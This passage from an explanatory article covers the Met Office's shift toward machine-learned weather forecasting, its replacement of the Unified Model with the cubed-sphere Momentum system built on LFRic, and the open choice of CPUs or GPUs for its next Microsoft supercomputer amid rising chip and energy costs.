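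Climate projections are much harder to hand over to machine learning, because they concern conditions that are not in any record of past weather. Belcher describes AI for climate as "in infancy" and expects climate models with a grid of about a kilometre to need enormous computers. If machine learning takes over more of the weather forecasting, climate scientists could easily use the computing time this frees, and the Met Office would use some of its physics-based simulations to train the next machine-learned models. It might then need just as much computing for physics as before, but with fewer hourly deadlines.

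### From the Unified Model to Momentum

The Met Office also plans to replace its physics-based software, the Unified Model, with a new system called Momentum, mainly because the Unified Model's global grid does not suit machines with very large numbers of processors.

The Unified Model's grid follows lines of latitude and longitude. The lines of longitude meet at the poles, so the grid points crowd together there. A global grid of about five million columns could have 2,560 columns around each line of latitude and 1,920 from pole to pole. Neighbouring columns would then be nearly 16 km apart from east to west at the equator. On a circle 10 km from the North Pole, which is only 63 km around, they would be about 25 metres apart.

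This wastes computation on a place where few people need a forecast, but the bigger problem is communication between cores. A wind of 50 metres a second carries air 15 km in a five-minute step. That distance is about one column near the equator but can be hundreds near the pole, where the air may cross dozens of the patches that the program assigns to different cores. A core there needs data from many others, not just a thin edge copied from its neighbours. Adding more cores makes the patches smaller and this problem worse.

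Momentum instead uses a "cubed sphere", the grid you would get by drawing a square grid on each face of a cube and then inflating the cube into a ball. Five million columns would give each of the six faces a grid of about 913 by 913, with columns roughly 11 km apart everywhere. The grid has no poles where lines meet. The corners of the cube need special treatment, but points do not bunch together there in the same way.

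The other big change is in how scientists write the program. Momentum's underlying software, LFRic, is named after Lewis Fry Richardson, who attempted a numerical forecast by hand during the First World War. He took six weeks to calculate six hours of weather and, as Selwood and Catlow note, the result was wrong. LFRic keeps the scientific code separate from the instructions for dividing work among processors. A scientist writes how a column of air should change, and a tool called PSyclone generates the code to run this in parallel. To move to a new type of processor, programmers should be able to change PSyclone's instructions without changing most of the scientific code.

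This should eventually allow Momentum to run on GPUs. The Met Office lists GPU work on both the atmosphere software and the ocean model, but no published test seems to show a complete Momentum forecast meeting its deadlines on GPUs. A model that runs only partly on GPUs may gain little, because moving data between CPUs and GPUs takes time.

In *The Next Generation Modelling Systems Programme*, the Met Office planned to start using Momentum operationally on the first Microsoft supercomputer before moving it to the next one, expected in 2027. It now aims to have Momentum ready for operational forecasting, and for the next supercomputer, by 2027/28. A Met Office page about AI already refers to "our operational Momentum Model", but the FastNet trial still starts from the Unified Model, so the Met Office seems to have adopted the new name before replacing the software.

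### What kind of machine should come next?

Generation 2, the second supercomputer in the contract, must have three times the capacity of the first, but neither the Met Office nor Microsoft seems to have announced which processors it will use or exactly when it will arrive.

Generation 1's late start has made it harder to choose a date for Generation 2. Under the original plan, each machine would have run for about five years. If Generation 2 arrives at the start of 2028, Generation 1 will have produced live forecasts for less than three years. If Generation 1 runs for a full five years, Generation 2 will not start until May 2030 and will have just over two years before the programme ends in July 2032, though the optional two-year extension would give it longer.

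The Met Office's choice of processors depends more on Momentum than on FastNet. Training a machine-learned model takes little computing by the standards of a weather service. Chappell and colleagues used 2,460 GPU-hours to train the combined global and UK model, on at most 64 of the thousands of GPUs in Isambard-AI in Bristol. At a hypothetical price of £5 per GPU-hour, renting them would have cost about £12,300.

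Developers need many attempts to get one good model, and Highfield puts training at tens of thousands of GPU-hours. But training is occasional, so it suits rented machines better than reserved ones. Running the finished model every few hours would take very little computing. The Met Office could therefore make Generation 2 another CPU machine and rent GPUs from Azure when it needed them.

GPUs would make more sense if Momentum ran well on them, because the physics-based models would then use them all day. If Momentum ran poorly on them, a GPU machine could have a high peak speed and still produce fewer forecasts. A mixture of CPUs and GPUs is technically the safest choice, but the Met Office would have to decide the proportions well before delivery, and a wrong guess could leave part of the machine idle. Belcher's slides list "CPUs + GPUs" as the hardware the new modelling software should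 be able to use, which leaves all these options open.

The required threefold increase is also harder to interpret than it was in 2021. If it is again measured by the volume of forecasts, the Met Office could use machine learning to produce three times as many global forecasts on a small fraction of the present machine. The target is therefore useful only if it refers to physics-based work, or if the Met Office and Microsoft agree on a new mix of tasks to measure.

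In 2025 Selwood and Catlow wrote that more computing was getting harder to obtain because chips were improving more slowly and demand was pushing up the prices of silicon and electricity. They then asked whether AI was "a potential saviour". The AI industry accounts for much of the demand for chips and power, so the Met Office may need machine learning partly to avoid costs that AI has helped to raise.

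Richard Lawrence, now the Met Office's principal fellow for technology, made a similar point at a panel reported in the Met Office's *From data to decisions*. He said supercomputers used to get faster every year for about the same money, but that this had changed dramatically in the previous two years. Michèle Weiland of EPCC, the supercomputing centre at the University of Edinburgh, added that AI rather than science now drives the development of new hardware. Because AI companies are buying so many chips of a different kind, manufacturers have less reason to design chips for weather models.

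The panel disagreed about energy. Niall Robinson of Nvidia, which sells GPUs, said AI was "nothing but positive" for the energy needed to make a forecast. Weiland objected that this ignored training. The figures from Chappell and colleagues support Robinson for this kind of model. If each GPU and its share of the computer used about a kilowatt, the training run took roughly 2.5 megawatt-hours. The Met Office's four Crays would use that in about 20 minutes if they draw 7.8 megawatts, an estimate based on the South Korean machines. A thousand such runs would use about as much electricity as the Crays use in two weeks, though this leaves out the computing that went into ERA5.

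The fixed price should, in principle, protect the Met Office from more expensive chips and power. But it also gives Microsoft a reason to meet the threefold target as cheaply as it can, or to delay buying the machine if it expects prices to fall. The market check in the contract is most useful to the Met Office when computing gets cheaper, because the Met Office can then ask for more computing for its money. If prices keep rising, the check will show that the Met Office already has a good deal, but will do little to get it a better machine.
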